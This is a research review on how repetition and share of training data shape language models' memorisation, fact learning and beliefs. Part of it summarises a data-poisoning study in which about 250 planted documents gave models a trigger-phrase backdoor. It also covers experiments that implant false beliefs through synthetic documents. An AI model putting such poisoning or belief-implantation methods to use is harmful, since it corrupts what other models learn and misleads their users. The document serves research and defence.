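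A similar experiment used real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, which made up a fixed 10% of the training data. Removing half of the biographies made the model learn four times as many facts. Gu and colleagues also added very short versions that listed only a person's name, birth date and occupation. These state each fact in fewer tokens, so each fact appears more often. Roughly doubling the frequency in this way again made the model learn about four times as many facts, and roughly tripling it made the model learn about 20 times as many. The number of learned facts grew much faster than the frequency, as one would expect near a threshold.

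### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted documents in the training data to make models respond abnormally to a particular phrase. Their models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. In every model, 250 documents were enough to cause this response, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

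In that comparison, the amount of data grew with the size of the model. If larger models learn more from each document, the share could therefore matter even though the count stayed constant. Gu and colleagues' formula predicts something like this. If the threshold share is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model size, and the amount of data is proportional to M, the threshold count is proportional to 1/M^α. With α = 0.283, a 13B model would need about 42% of the count that a 600M model needs, even though it is trained on more than 20 times as much data.

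Model size doesn't fully explain the result, however. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the same number of planted documents had a similar effect. In another experiment, they continued training a half-trained 6.9B model with planted documents at shares between 0.1% and 5%. The effect depended mainly on the number of planted documents used in training. These comparisons are better evidence that the count matters, because model size didn't change within each one.

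"Near-constant" is a coarse description. The main experiments used 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the number required could vary between just over 100 and 250 without changing which runs succeeded. But the effect appeared at similar points during training, especially with 500 documents, which suggests that the variation was small. The effect wasn't permanent, since further training on ordinary text gradually weakened it in the 6.9B model.

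### Gains and losses between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's knowledge of a fact changes between one occurrence and the next. They resumed training OLMo, an open model whose intermediate versions and training data are public, and added passages about invented subjects. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

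The log-probability of a fact jumped soon after the model trained on a passage containing it, then fell until the next exposure. The first exposure gave the largest gain, and later ones gave smaller, roughly equal gains. A 7B model gained more per exposure than a 1B model, but a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion.

After the last exposure, the remaining fraction of the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. When the 7B model saw exact copies after 500 billion tokens of earlier training, each tenfold increase in time removed another 25 percentage points. Chang and colleagues extended these lines to estimate when none of the gain would remain. Most of their estimates for the 7B model lie between about 70 billion and 700 billion tokens, if their logarithms are to base 10. Natural logarithms would put that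 point before the end of a single batch. These figures are long extrapolations, because the study followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. With batches a sixteenth as large, the estimates fell to between 2 billion and 9 billion tokens.

From this, Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold. If a fact recurs at intervals longer than the model takes to forget it, each gain disappears before the next occurrence, and more training won't help the model learn it. A limit on the interval is also a limit on share, because a fact that occurs once every 100 billion tokens makes up a fixed share of the data. Chang and colleagues observed models forgetting between exposures, but the threshold is still a hypothesis because they didn't test facts at such long intervals. They also note that the true threshold may differ from their estimates.

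A simplified calculation shows how forgetting could make the count matter in short runs and the share in long ones. Suppose every exposure adds the same gain, and each gain fades separately by 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of tokens since the exposure, until nothing is left after 100 billion. If the exposures are spread evenly over a run of 100 billion tokens, an average of 11% of each gain remains at the end. In a run of 500 billion, the gains from the first 400 billion have faded completely, so the same number of exposures leaves only a fifth as much. The final effect is therefore proportional to the share in runs of 100 billion tokens or more. In shorter runs, an average of 41% remains after 6 billion tokens and 26% after 24 billion, so training on four times as much data reduces the effect by only about a third.

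This fits several of the results. Chang and colleagues estimate that a gain disappears from 1B models after about 13 billion to 135 billion tokens. By the end of its training, Wei and colleagues' 1B model had forgotten the texts it saw in the first quarter, which ended 75 billion tokens earlier. The runs of 6 billion and 24 billion tokens match the shortest and longest runs of Souly and colleagues' 600M model, in which a loss of a third might be hard to notice.

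Forgetting explains the other results less well. By the same calculation, Souly and colleagues' 13B model should have kept about an eighth as much of each gain as their 600M model, yet the effect was no weaker. The larger model might make up the difference by gaining more from each exposure, but nobody has measured whether it gains enough. Forgetting at these rates doesn't explain Gu and colleagues' threshold either. At a share of 20%, each biography recurred about every 170 million tokens, hundreds of times more often than once per 100 billion tokens. Forgetting could prevent learning at that spacing only if their 70M model forgot far faster than OLMo, so limited capacity is the better explanation.

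### When the count decides and when the share does

Gu and colleagues observed both patterns in one experiment. They varied the biographies' share of the training data, r, from 80% down to 20% and recorded how many training steps the 70M model needed to reach a given accuracy. Above 40%, the number of steps grew linearly with 1/r, so halving the share roughly doubled the training time. The model therefore had to see each biography about the same number of times at any share in that range, which means that the number of occurrences determined when it learned.

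As the share fell below 40%, the time needed to learn the biographies grew much faster. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice what an exponential curve predicted. At 20%, even 3,000 appearances weren't enough. The model could therefore learn the biographies in practice only if their share was high enough, and the number of appearances then determined how soon it learned them.

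This was measured for small models and synthetic biographies. Applying it to the other studies is an inference, but a rough calculation supports it. The 70M model's threshold was about one appearance every 107 million tokens. If the threshold scales with model size as Gu and colleagues predict, it would be about one appearance every 1.7 billion tokens for a 600M model and every 87 billion for a 13B model. When Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, one appeared about every 48 million tokens in their smallest model's training data and about every billion in their largest model's. Both frequencies are well above the predicted thresholds, where the count should matter most.

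The same scaling gives a threshold of about 120 copies for the 1B model and 10 for the 8B model in Wei and colleagues' larger corpus. The 1B model's scores rise most between 16 and 256 copies, and the 8B model's between 4 and 64. Their copy counts therefore lie on both sides of the estimated threshold, where diluting the data should make the most difference. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation takes a threshold for completing facts in a very small model and applies it to different texts, different tests and much larger models.

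If this is right, capacity doesn't explain the limit that Souly and colleagues found, since 100 documents would have been plenty. A model may instead need a minimum number of updates to learn the behaviour. The 6.9B model needed more of the documents when many of them fell into the same batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because the same number of documents then provides fewer separate updates. They leave that explanation for further work.

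### What the test measures

The apparent size of the effect also depends on the test. Wei and colleagues' 8B model had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in the smaller corpus than on passages it hadn't seen, but it didn't reproduce passages word for word more often until they had appeared about 16 times. A study that measured only loss would therefore report a lower threshold than one that measured only exact reproduction.

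Dilution can also go undetected when scores reach the test's maximum. At 256 copies, the 1B and 8B models both scored almost exactly 1 in the table, although they differed greatly at 16. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of 50 in perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the output is) as a success, and with 250 or 500 documents all their models ended above 200. The effect could therefore have weakened somewhat without falling below the threshold for success. This may explain part of the difference between their results and those of Wei and colleagues, but no one has run both kinds of test on the same added material.

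The studies also count different things. All 250 documents taught the same response, so 250 is the number of times one pattern occurred. Each of the 320,000 biographies was a separate pattern with its own facts to store, so "30% of the data" is the combined share of many patterns.

Copies and paraphrases of the same fact aren't interchangeable. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and added one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. With as few as four copies, their models gave the added sentence a higher probability than its paraphrase more often than chance, so repetition had strengthened the wording as well as the content.

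They also trained models on biographies in which every occurrence was a different paraphrase. When the 8B model was given the rest of a biography and had to choose the missing detail from a list, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high counts. Paraphrasing therefore seems to help a model recall a fact in a new context, although this depended on the size of the model and the form of the question. Paraphrasing didn't help with multiple-choice test questions, where models trained on paraphrases of the questions, together with the answers, did no better than chance on the originals.

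Chang and colleagues found that exact copies gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, even when the test sentence was itself a paraphrase. In the main runs of the 7B model, the gains from copies mostly faded faster than those from paraphrases, and the two ended at similar levels. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason removing duplicates from training data helps. But the difference in forgetting was not clear in the 1B model or in the runs with smaller batches, and in a few comparisons the gains from paraphrases faded faster.

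### When other documents contradict the pattern

A pattern that nothing in the data contradicts should survive dilution better, but this doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. A lack of contradiction isn't enough to make memorisation depend only on the count. The people in Wei and colleagues' biographies were invented, so the web text didn't contradict them, yet the model still remembered them less well when the corpus was larger. None of these studies varied how much of the data contradicted a pattern while keeping its count and the size of the corpus fixed, so the effect of contradiction has to be inferred from the training loss.

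When documents disagree, the loss depends on each answer's share of the documents that address the question, rather than its share of the whole corpus. In the earlier example, where 90 documents answer X and 10 answer Y, Y's share is 10%. Adding a billion documents on other subjects reduces both answers' share of the corpus but doesn't change that figure. Adding ten more documents that answer Y raises it to 20 in 110, or about 18%, although the corpus has hardly changed.

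Unrelated text could still put the minority answer at a disadvantage if the model's capacity is limited. Even if a model can identify the ten documents with Y as medical journals, learning that exception takes extra capacity, and the exception appears only a ninth as often as the majority answer. Nobody has tested whether Gu and colleagues' formula holds for such exceptions. If it does, and if each answer takes the same capacity to store, a model would have to be about five and a half times as large to learn the journals' answer as to learn the majority's. In a sufficiently diluted corpus, models between those two sizes would then learn only X.

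## What repeated text does to verbatim memory

Verbatim memorisation is the simplest case for studying how a pattern's weight depends on how often it appears in the training data. Few texts share the first fifty words of a long passage and then continue differently, so almost every copy pushes the model towards the same next token. When documents give conflicting answers to a question, each answer takes probability away from the others.

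### Testing whether a model has memorised a passage

The standard test of verbatim memorisation is an extraction test. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) count a passage as extractable only if greedy decoding from its opening (the prefix) exactly reproduces the next 50 tokens (about 25 words).

This test misses passages that a model can reproduce almost exactly. Some passages that occur thousands of times in their data still fail, many because the output differs in a few unimportant characters. The result also depends on how much of the passage the model is given. Their largest model completed 33% of the test passages from a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% from a prefix of 450. According to Xiong and colleagues, repeated random sampling can also recover text that greedy decoding misses. A model can also pass the test on a passage it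 never trained on if the text is predictable enough.

A loss-based test compares the model's loss on a passage with a baseline, an estimate of what the loss would have been without training on that passage. The baseline is necessary because some text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, is easy to predict without having been memorised. Common baselines include another model's loss on the passage, the passage's length after compression, and the average loss on slightly altered versions of it. Only retraining without the passage, as in counterfactual memorisation, measures the baseline directly. The other methods estimate it, and a poor estimate can make a passage look memorised when it isn't.

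The two tests can give different results for the same passage. If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage, but random sampling would produce all of it only about 0.5% of the time. If training raises each correct token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss falls by half, but greedy decoding will probably still fail.

### The findings of 2022

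Carlini and colleagues tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, an open 825-gigabyte text collection. Because a random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages, they searched the whole collection for repeats and took 1,000 passages for each combination of length and number of copies, about 500,000 in total.

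Each doubling of the number of copies in the training data raised the share of extractable passages by about the same number of percentage points. The share also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

To check that the models weren't just good at guessing, the researchers gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately included a lot of repeated text in the sample. When they drew 1,000-token passages at random, the largest model could complete the last 50 tokens of only 7% of them, and the largest GPT-2 model could do so for 2%.

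In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured what models reproduce without a prefix. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared in the generated text. They then scaled the counts to what they would be if the generated text were as large as the training data. On this scale, a model that had memorised its data perfectly would produce a string with d copies in the training data about d times.

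The real models produced training strings much less often than that, especially strings that occurred only once. They generated a string with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a string with one copy, so over this range the output grew with roughly the cube of the count. If the models had matched the proportions in the data, they would have generated it only 10 times as often.

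Part of the effect may come from multiplying token probabilities, because a model produces a string only if it picks every token correctly. If each of 20 tokens becomes 41% more probable, the whole string becomes about 1,000 times more probable. But the rise should then be steeper for longer strings, and Kandpal and colleagues found nearly the same curve for strings of different lengths. They leave the cause to future work.

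They also found that doubling the number of passes over the data made the model output training strings about three times as often, regardless of how many copies of a string the data contained. Under a cubic relationship, the model would output them eight times as often. Extra passes raise a string's count without changing its share of the data, so this is weak evidence that copies have more effect when they also raise the share. The comparison is rough because the cubic relationship is only an average over part of the range.

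The effect of each additional copy shrinks in one study and grows in the other because the studies measure different things. If a string's chance of appearing without a prompt rises from one in a billion to one in a million, Kandpal's measure rises a thousandfold, while an extraction test may fail both times. Extraction rates also can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually level off.

Retraining gives good evidence that repetition causes verbatim copying. Kandpal and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on C4 and the other on a version of C4 without long repeated strings. In a million samples from each, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from its training data, while the other produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

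The number of copies in a published dataset doesn't predict memorisation equally well for every model, though. Carlini and colleagues tested the OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, despite being about 500 times larger. They couldn't tell whether careful data preparation or small differences in the datasets' contents caused this.

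### Exact copy counts in open training data

Later work can count copies more easily because the pretraining data of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, are public, and a free index, infini-gram, gives the exact number of times any sequence occurs in them. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used these counts to measure how many times a sentence must appear in the training data before its presence there can be detected from a model's loss.

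The main test used sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. For comparison, Nik Khah replaced one word in a sentence with a near-synonym and checked that the new version never occurred in the data. A second set contained 12 famous lines, such as the openings of well-known books. The detection score means the same as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters.

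| Sentences | Copies in the training data | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle of novels | 1–9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of novels | 10–99 | 0.59 |
| From the middle of novels | 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | about 1,200 (median) | 0.83 |

Between 1 and 999 copies, the score didn't rise. It was clearly higher for the famous lines, but there were only 12 of them, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.65 to 0.98. Famous lines may also be easy to predict for reasons other than their number of copies.

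A second design compared two models on the same sentence, to control for differences between sentences. If OLMo-2's data contain a sentence more often than Pythia's, OLMo-2 should have a relatively lower loss on it. Nik Khah tested 747 sentences and compared each one only with others from the same book, in case one model family predicted a particular author's writing better. The correlation was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for models with 12 or 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Differences in the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation, and the result for the larger pair wasn't statistically significant.

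This design can't settle what happens with famous lines, because all 12 were more common in OLMo-2's data than in Pythia's, by fairly similar ratios. Model size gives some evidence of memory. The models' preference for the original line over an edited version, measured as a difference in loss, grew from 0.55 per token at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 13 billion. Fame alone doesn't explain the increase, because the lines were equally famous at every model size. However, 12 lines are too few for a firm conclusion.

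The edited sentences also show that good writing can look like memory in a loss-based test. In more than 90% of pairs, the model had a lower loss on the novelist's sentence than on the version with one word replaced. The typical difference was about 0.4 per token, enough to make each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. But the difference was the same, within the margin of error, for sentences with one copy and sentences with a hundred. The loss seems to have been lower mainly because the original word fitted better.

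These results are more consistent with the extraction tests than they may seem. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies, but it was given 150 tokens of preceding text, while Nik Khah's short sentences had none. Wei and colleagues' 1B model gave a clear signal at 64 copies when they inserted passages at random, so a thousand copies isn't a general threshold. Nik Khah's counts are also minimums, because the index can miss a copy that has a different quotation mark or line break.

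### What one more copy adds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of near-duplicates in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They fine-tuned models under four conditions: with a particular text, with only its near-duplicates, with both, and with neither.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on passages from CC-News, a web news collection. They used 200 passages with natural near-duplicates and 100 without. They set a loss-based test for training data to wrongly flag 1% of absent passages when the near-duplicates were absent too. When the model had trained on the near-duplicates, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of the absent passages. Near-duplicates, which a count of exact copies leaves out, can therefore affect the test almost as much as the passage itself.

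The next table gives detection scores for several tasks. The last column shows whether adding the exact text still has a detectable effect when its near-duplicates are already in the training data.

| Task | Exact text against neither | Near-duplicates against neither | Both against near-duplicates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Predicting news text (CC-News) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
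| Classifying news text (AG-News) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Predicting news text (AG-News) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The exact text still had a clear effect when the model learned to predict text, but almost none when it learned to classify. In the AG-News experiments, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 and the same texts for both tasks, with paraphrases in place of near-duplicates, so the difference comes from the training objective rather than from comparing images with text. The classifiers' scores were low to begin with and could not fall far. But even for the 24 most detectable images, eight near-duplicates removed most of the effect.

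Liu and colleagues also tested whether a ninth exact copy makes a difference when the data already contains eight. With GPT-2 and passages from Wikipedia, they could still tell nine copies from eight with a detection score of 0.87, which is an advantage of 0.74 (twice the score's distance from 0.5). With images, eight exact copies reduced the effect of adding the original from 1.34 standard deviations to 0.04.

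Multiplying the count by the remaining error helps explain the contrast. An image classifier predicts one label per image, and once it has learned that label from eight copies, almost no error remains for a ninth to correct. A language model still has some error at every token. In the Wikipedia experiment, adding the exact passage lowered the loss by about 0.08 per token, spread fairly evenly over 56 tokens. These small reductions add up to make the whole sequence about 90 times as probable.

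The effect shrinks with repetition, even in text. In a related experiment, the advantage was 0.90 when a passage had no near-duplicates in the data. It fell to 0.81 after 2 exposures to near-duplicates, 0.62 after 8 and 0.39 after 16.

All of these models were fine-tuned on small datasets. In the CC-News experiment, the background text was only about 6,000 passages, so a single copy was a far larger share of the data than it would be in pretraining. The results show that a language model can still learn more about a passage's wording after eight copies, but not that anyone could detect a ninth copy among trillions of tokens. Nik Khah's results suggest that detecting it would be very difficult.

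### What the number of copies leaves unexplained

Models can reproduce some predictable passages that they have seen rarely or never. The passages GPT-2 completed without having trained on the Pile were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. GPT-2's own training data may have contained some of them, so its 6% isn't an exact measure of how much is predictable. Predictability can also reverse the usual effect of repetition. In T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, Carlini and colleagues found that passages with 138 to 158 copies, which consisted mostly of blank space, were memorised more often than those with 159 to 196.

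Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested whether a passage's complexity, measured by its intrinsic dimension, explains some of the remaining variation. If the vectors a language model computes for the passage's tokens are treated as points, the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe how those points are spread out. Arnold estimated it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, using vectors from a separate model, BERT. An extract from a website's privacy policy scored 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town with hippos and crocodiles nearby scored 9.07.

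Arnold then ran extraction tests on GPT-Neo models using 1,000 passages of equal length from the Pile. Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, all the models memorised complex ones less often than simple ones. Between 10 and 100 copies, the large models still did so, but the small ones memorised complex passages slightly more often than simple ones. Between 100 and 1,000 copies, complexity made almost no difference. Complexity therefore seems to matter most when a passage is rare, and enough repetition can remove its effect.

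Uncounted near-duplicates could also produce this pattern. Thousands of websites have privacy policies with almost the same wording, so a simple passage with five exact copies may also have many slightly altered ones. Arnold counted only exact copies and acknowledges that near-duplicates account for most memorised text in large collections. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of simplicity from that of repetition.

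In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined redundancy, meaning how much of a text a reader could predict from the rest. They tested Pythia models on about 10,000 passages, scored how much of each continuation the model reproduced, and classed passages that scored above 0.5 as memorised. Among memorised passages, the average score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions increased from 0 to 60. They also report that about 79% of memorised passages had low redundancy.

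We can learn little from the first result about whether repetition matters. A passage that already scores 0.95 has almost no room to improve, and dividing passages by their score hides any effect repetition had in getting them above 0.5. The redundancy result is hard to interpret because the paper's formula can't produce a value above 2, but the reported values are between 4.0 and 4.45. The abstract also describes more redundant content as more memorable, which contradicts the 79% figure. The study's question about redundancy is reasonable, but its results don't reliably show which way the effect goes.

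*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) provides better evidence that the training objective matters. Zhang and Emami trained models on the same data and changed only the loss, mixing ordinary cross-entropy with a version calculated at a temperature of 0.1. With the ordinary loss, rare sequences had a total loss about 4.4 higher than frequent ones. When the altered version made up 80% of the mixture, both kinds of sequence had a lower loss and the gap fell to 2.5 (29.7 for rare sequences and 27.2 for frequent ones). Sequences that occurred only once also became easier to predict.

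Zhang and Emami suggest that the altered loss reinforces predictions the model is already confident about, but their formula implies something different when there are only two candidate tokens. If the correct token has a probability of 0.6, the altered loss raises its score by 0.17, compared with 0.4 under the ordinary loss. If the probability is 0.4, the altered loss raises the score by about 9.8, compared with 0.6. The altered loss therefore acts mainly on tokens that the model ranks too low, which would help explain why it narrowed the gap for rare sequences. Either way, how well a model remembers a rare text depends on the loss as well as on the number of copies.

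### Remembering the words and accepting the claim

These tests measure whether a model has retained a passage's wording, and they respond only weakly to paraphrases. When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicate news passages with paraphrases, the share of absent passages that a simple loss test wrongly identified as training data fell from 88% to 10%. Heavier fine-tuning made the effect of paraphrases stronger.

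A model can have a low loss on a passage without treating its claims as true. If a page calling the moon landing a hoax appears 500 times in the training data, a model may learn to continue it word for word, which lowers its training loss. The same model could still answer correctly when asked whether people have landed on the moon. An extraction test on the page would give the same result whichever answer the model gave.

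Whether a model retains a text's wording doesn't show how useful the text is either. The passages that every GPT-Neo model reproduced were mostly unconventional texts, such as code snippets and open-source licences that appear in many places. Exact recall is valuable for some texts, such as the legal clauses and dosage instructions that Zhang and Emami cite, but a dosage instruction can have the same number of copies and the same extraction score as a cookie notice.

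A model may have learned something from a passage even if it can't reproduce it. When Carlini and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models the start of a page of famous quotations, only the largest continued it correctly. The next two sizes down wrote other quotations and attributed them to famous people, so they had learned what such a page looks like without retaining its exact words.

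## Whether repetition changes what a model treats as true

Extraction tests can't show whether repeating a claim makes a model treat it as true, because a model can reproduce a false passage without treating its claims as true. To find out, researchers have to ask questions that never appeared in the training data and set tasks whose results depend on the claim.

### A working definition of belief

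In experiments, a language model can be said to believe a claim if its answers consistently fit the claim. They should fit when someone rephrases the question, when the question is only indirectly related to the claim, and when the model has to use the claim in a task. Experiments can use this working definition without settling the philosophical question of whether a model can believe anything in the ordinary sense.

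Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned this definition into a set of tests. To test whether a model believed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They also checked whether the model still held the belief when challenged, for example by having a second model argue against it for four turns.

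Researchers tried three ways of implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. The simplest was a prompt written to be as convincing as possible. Model editing changed the parameters associated with a particular fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

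Prompted models applied the false claims in practical tasks but often abandoned them in the debate. Edited models mostly failed to apply them outside the edited statement. The models trained on documents generally did well on both tests, so training on documents can teach a model to do more than repeat a sentence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Models trained to adopt whatever facts the prompt lists were more convincing than ordinary prompted models, but they gave in to repeated challenges more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

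A model can treat a claim as true in one test and as false in another. One model trained on documents about a false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of distance, used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

These experiments show that fine-tuning on documents can create a false belief in a model, but not how often a claim has to appear for the model to believe it. Half of the fine-tuning documents supported the false claim, a far larger share than any one falsehood is likely to have in pretraining data.

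### Memorising a document without learning its facts

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to separate memory for wording from knowledge of facts. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write a fact sheet for each, listing its people, places and other details. GPT-4o then used each sheet to write documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopaedia entries, and a set of questions about them. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document.

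The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional text and 95% ordinary web text. They measured verbatim memorisation with an extraction test on the last 50 tokens of each document, and knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions that were excluded from the training data.

Training on the documents raised accuracy on the questions, especially in larger models, while training on web text alone did not. The fact sheets stated the facts most directly, and models trained only on them memorised them fastest, soon reaching almost no loss, but improved least on the questions. When fictional text made up 50% or 100% of the data, the models seemed to go straight to verbatim memorisation, without first getting better at predicting related documents.

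The comparison doesn't establish that variety caused the difference, because the fact sheets and documents also differed in number, format and repetition. The training set contained only about 66 fact sheets, far fewer than the number of documents. Fictional text always made up 5% of the data, so the models went through the sheets many more times.

In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left all documents about a third of the events out of the training data. Accuracy on questions about those events still rose, only slightly less than on questions about the events that were included. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore can't have come from learning the particular facts. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's inventions tend to look like, or the events may have overlapped more than the researchers intended. The difference between the two groups of questions, which was small,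 is a better measure of what the models learned about specific events.

### Identical copies and varied restatements

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models on biographies of invented people. When each person had one biography with fixed wording, the models memorised the text but could answer few questions about it, even after further training on questions about other people. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models could answer the questions.

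Their explanation is that fixed wording lets a model learn each detail as a continuation of the sentences before it. If a person's employer always follows the same sentence about their university, the model can predict the employer without linking it directly to the name. A question that gives only the name then leaves out context the model relies on. Varying the order and wording makes the name the only consistent clue to each detail.

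Slocum and colleagues found something similar with false claims. A diverse set of documents did more to make models apply a claim in new contexts than simple paraphrases of one account did. Varying the kind of document therefore seems to help in addition to varying the sentences.

Experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues showed that restatements don't always do better than copies. Restatements have the clearest advantage when the question gives the model little of the original context, as most questions from users do.

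However, varied wording is weak evidence that a claim is true. In Slocum's experiments, all 40,000 documents about a given claim came from one description of an imaginary world, so they were no more independent than 40,000 copies. One author can now use a language model to produce thousands of varied documents. If models learn more from varied restatements than from exact copies, such an author could influence them more than someone who posts one article thousands of times. Removing duplicate text would leave the restatements in place.

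### Popular falsehoods

Misconceptions are a natural example of varied repetition, since many people state them in their own words. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested models on *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, which is consistent with models reproducing more misconceptions as they get better at predicting web text.

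This is indirect evidence about frequency, because Lin and colleagues didn't count how often each misconception or its correction appeared in the training data. They also chose many of the questions because a large version of GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, which probably exaggerated the weakness of large models. The models they tested date from 2021 or earlier, so the scores don't show how often current models repeat such errors.

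### State-coordinated text

Governments can repeat a message deliberately and on a much larger scale. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies, five of them about China, to examine whether such repetition affects models.

| Study | What the researchers did | What it can show about training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open corpus for text that overlaps with state-coordinated media | How much of this text the corpus contains |
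| 2 | Had commercial models complete distinctive phrases from that media | Whether the models probably trained on it |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on three kinds of Chinese text | What effect adding the text has |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English | Whether answers differ as the theory predicts |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with questions from real users | The same, for realistic questions |
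| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries with each country's press freedom | Whether the pattern is correlated with media control |

Waight and colleagues define state-coordinated media as text that the government scripted or selected. Their collection included 530,694 newspaper articles that they traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app. They found that about 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) in CulturaX, a corpus made from web crawls, shared many five-word sequences with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

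The paper describes 1.64% as about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison favours the state text, because it counts passages that overlap with state text on any website but counts only Wikipedia's own pages for Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for text overlap in both cases, they found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated articles as for Wikipedia pages.

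Most matching documents repeated only some passages, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. Much of this repetition remained in CulturaX even after duplicate documents had been removed. The sociologist Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, describes phrases moving through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like part of the general information environment (*The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs*, a 2026 summary from Princeton's school of public affairs). Even if a model could learn to discount official media, it would often have no official source to identify.

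In the second study, the researchers picked 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed characteristic phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases generally had more possible endings, so predictability doesn't explain the result.

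Waight and colleagues' own counts don't clearly support their suggestion that the state phrases were more heavily repeated. In CulturaX, the openings of the state phrases occurred a median of 89 times, compared with 3,469 times for the other phrases. Commercial training data may contain more copies of the state phrases than CulturaX does. If it doesn't, something besides the number of copies must explain why the models remembered the state phrases at least as well as the others, despite the state phrases being about 39 times rarer.

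### Which of the six studies are causal

Only the third study changed what a model trained on. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese text, on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled media, or on other Chinese documents from CulturaX. The two news collections matched in broad topic, year and article length. After each stage of training, the researchers taught the model to answer questions and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o then judged whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

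After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. A newer model, Llama 3.1, gave similar results. The effect was smaller when the researchers used Chinese instead of English examples to teach the models to answer questions.

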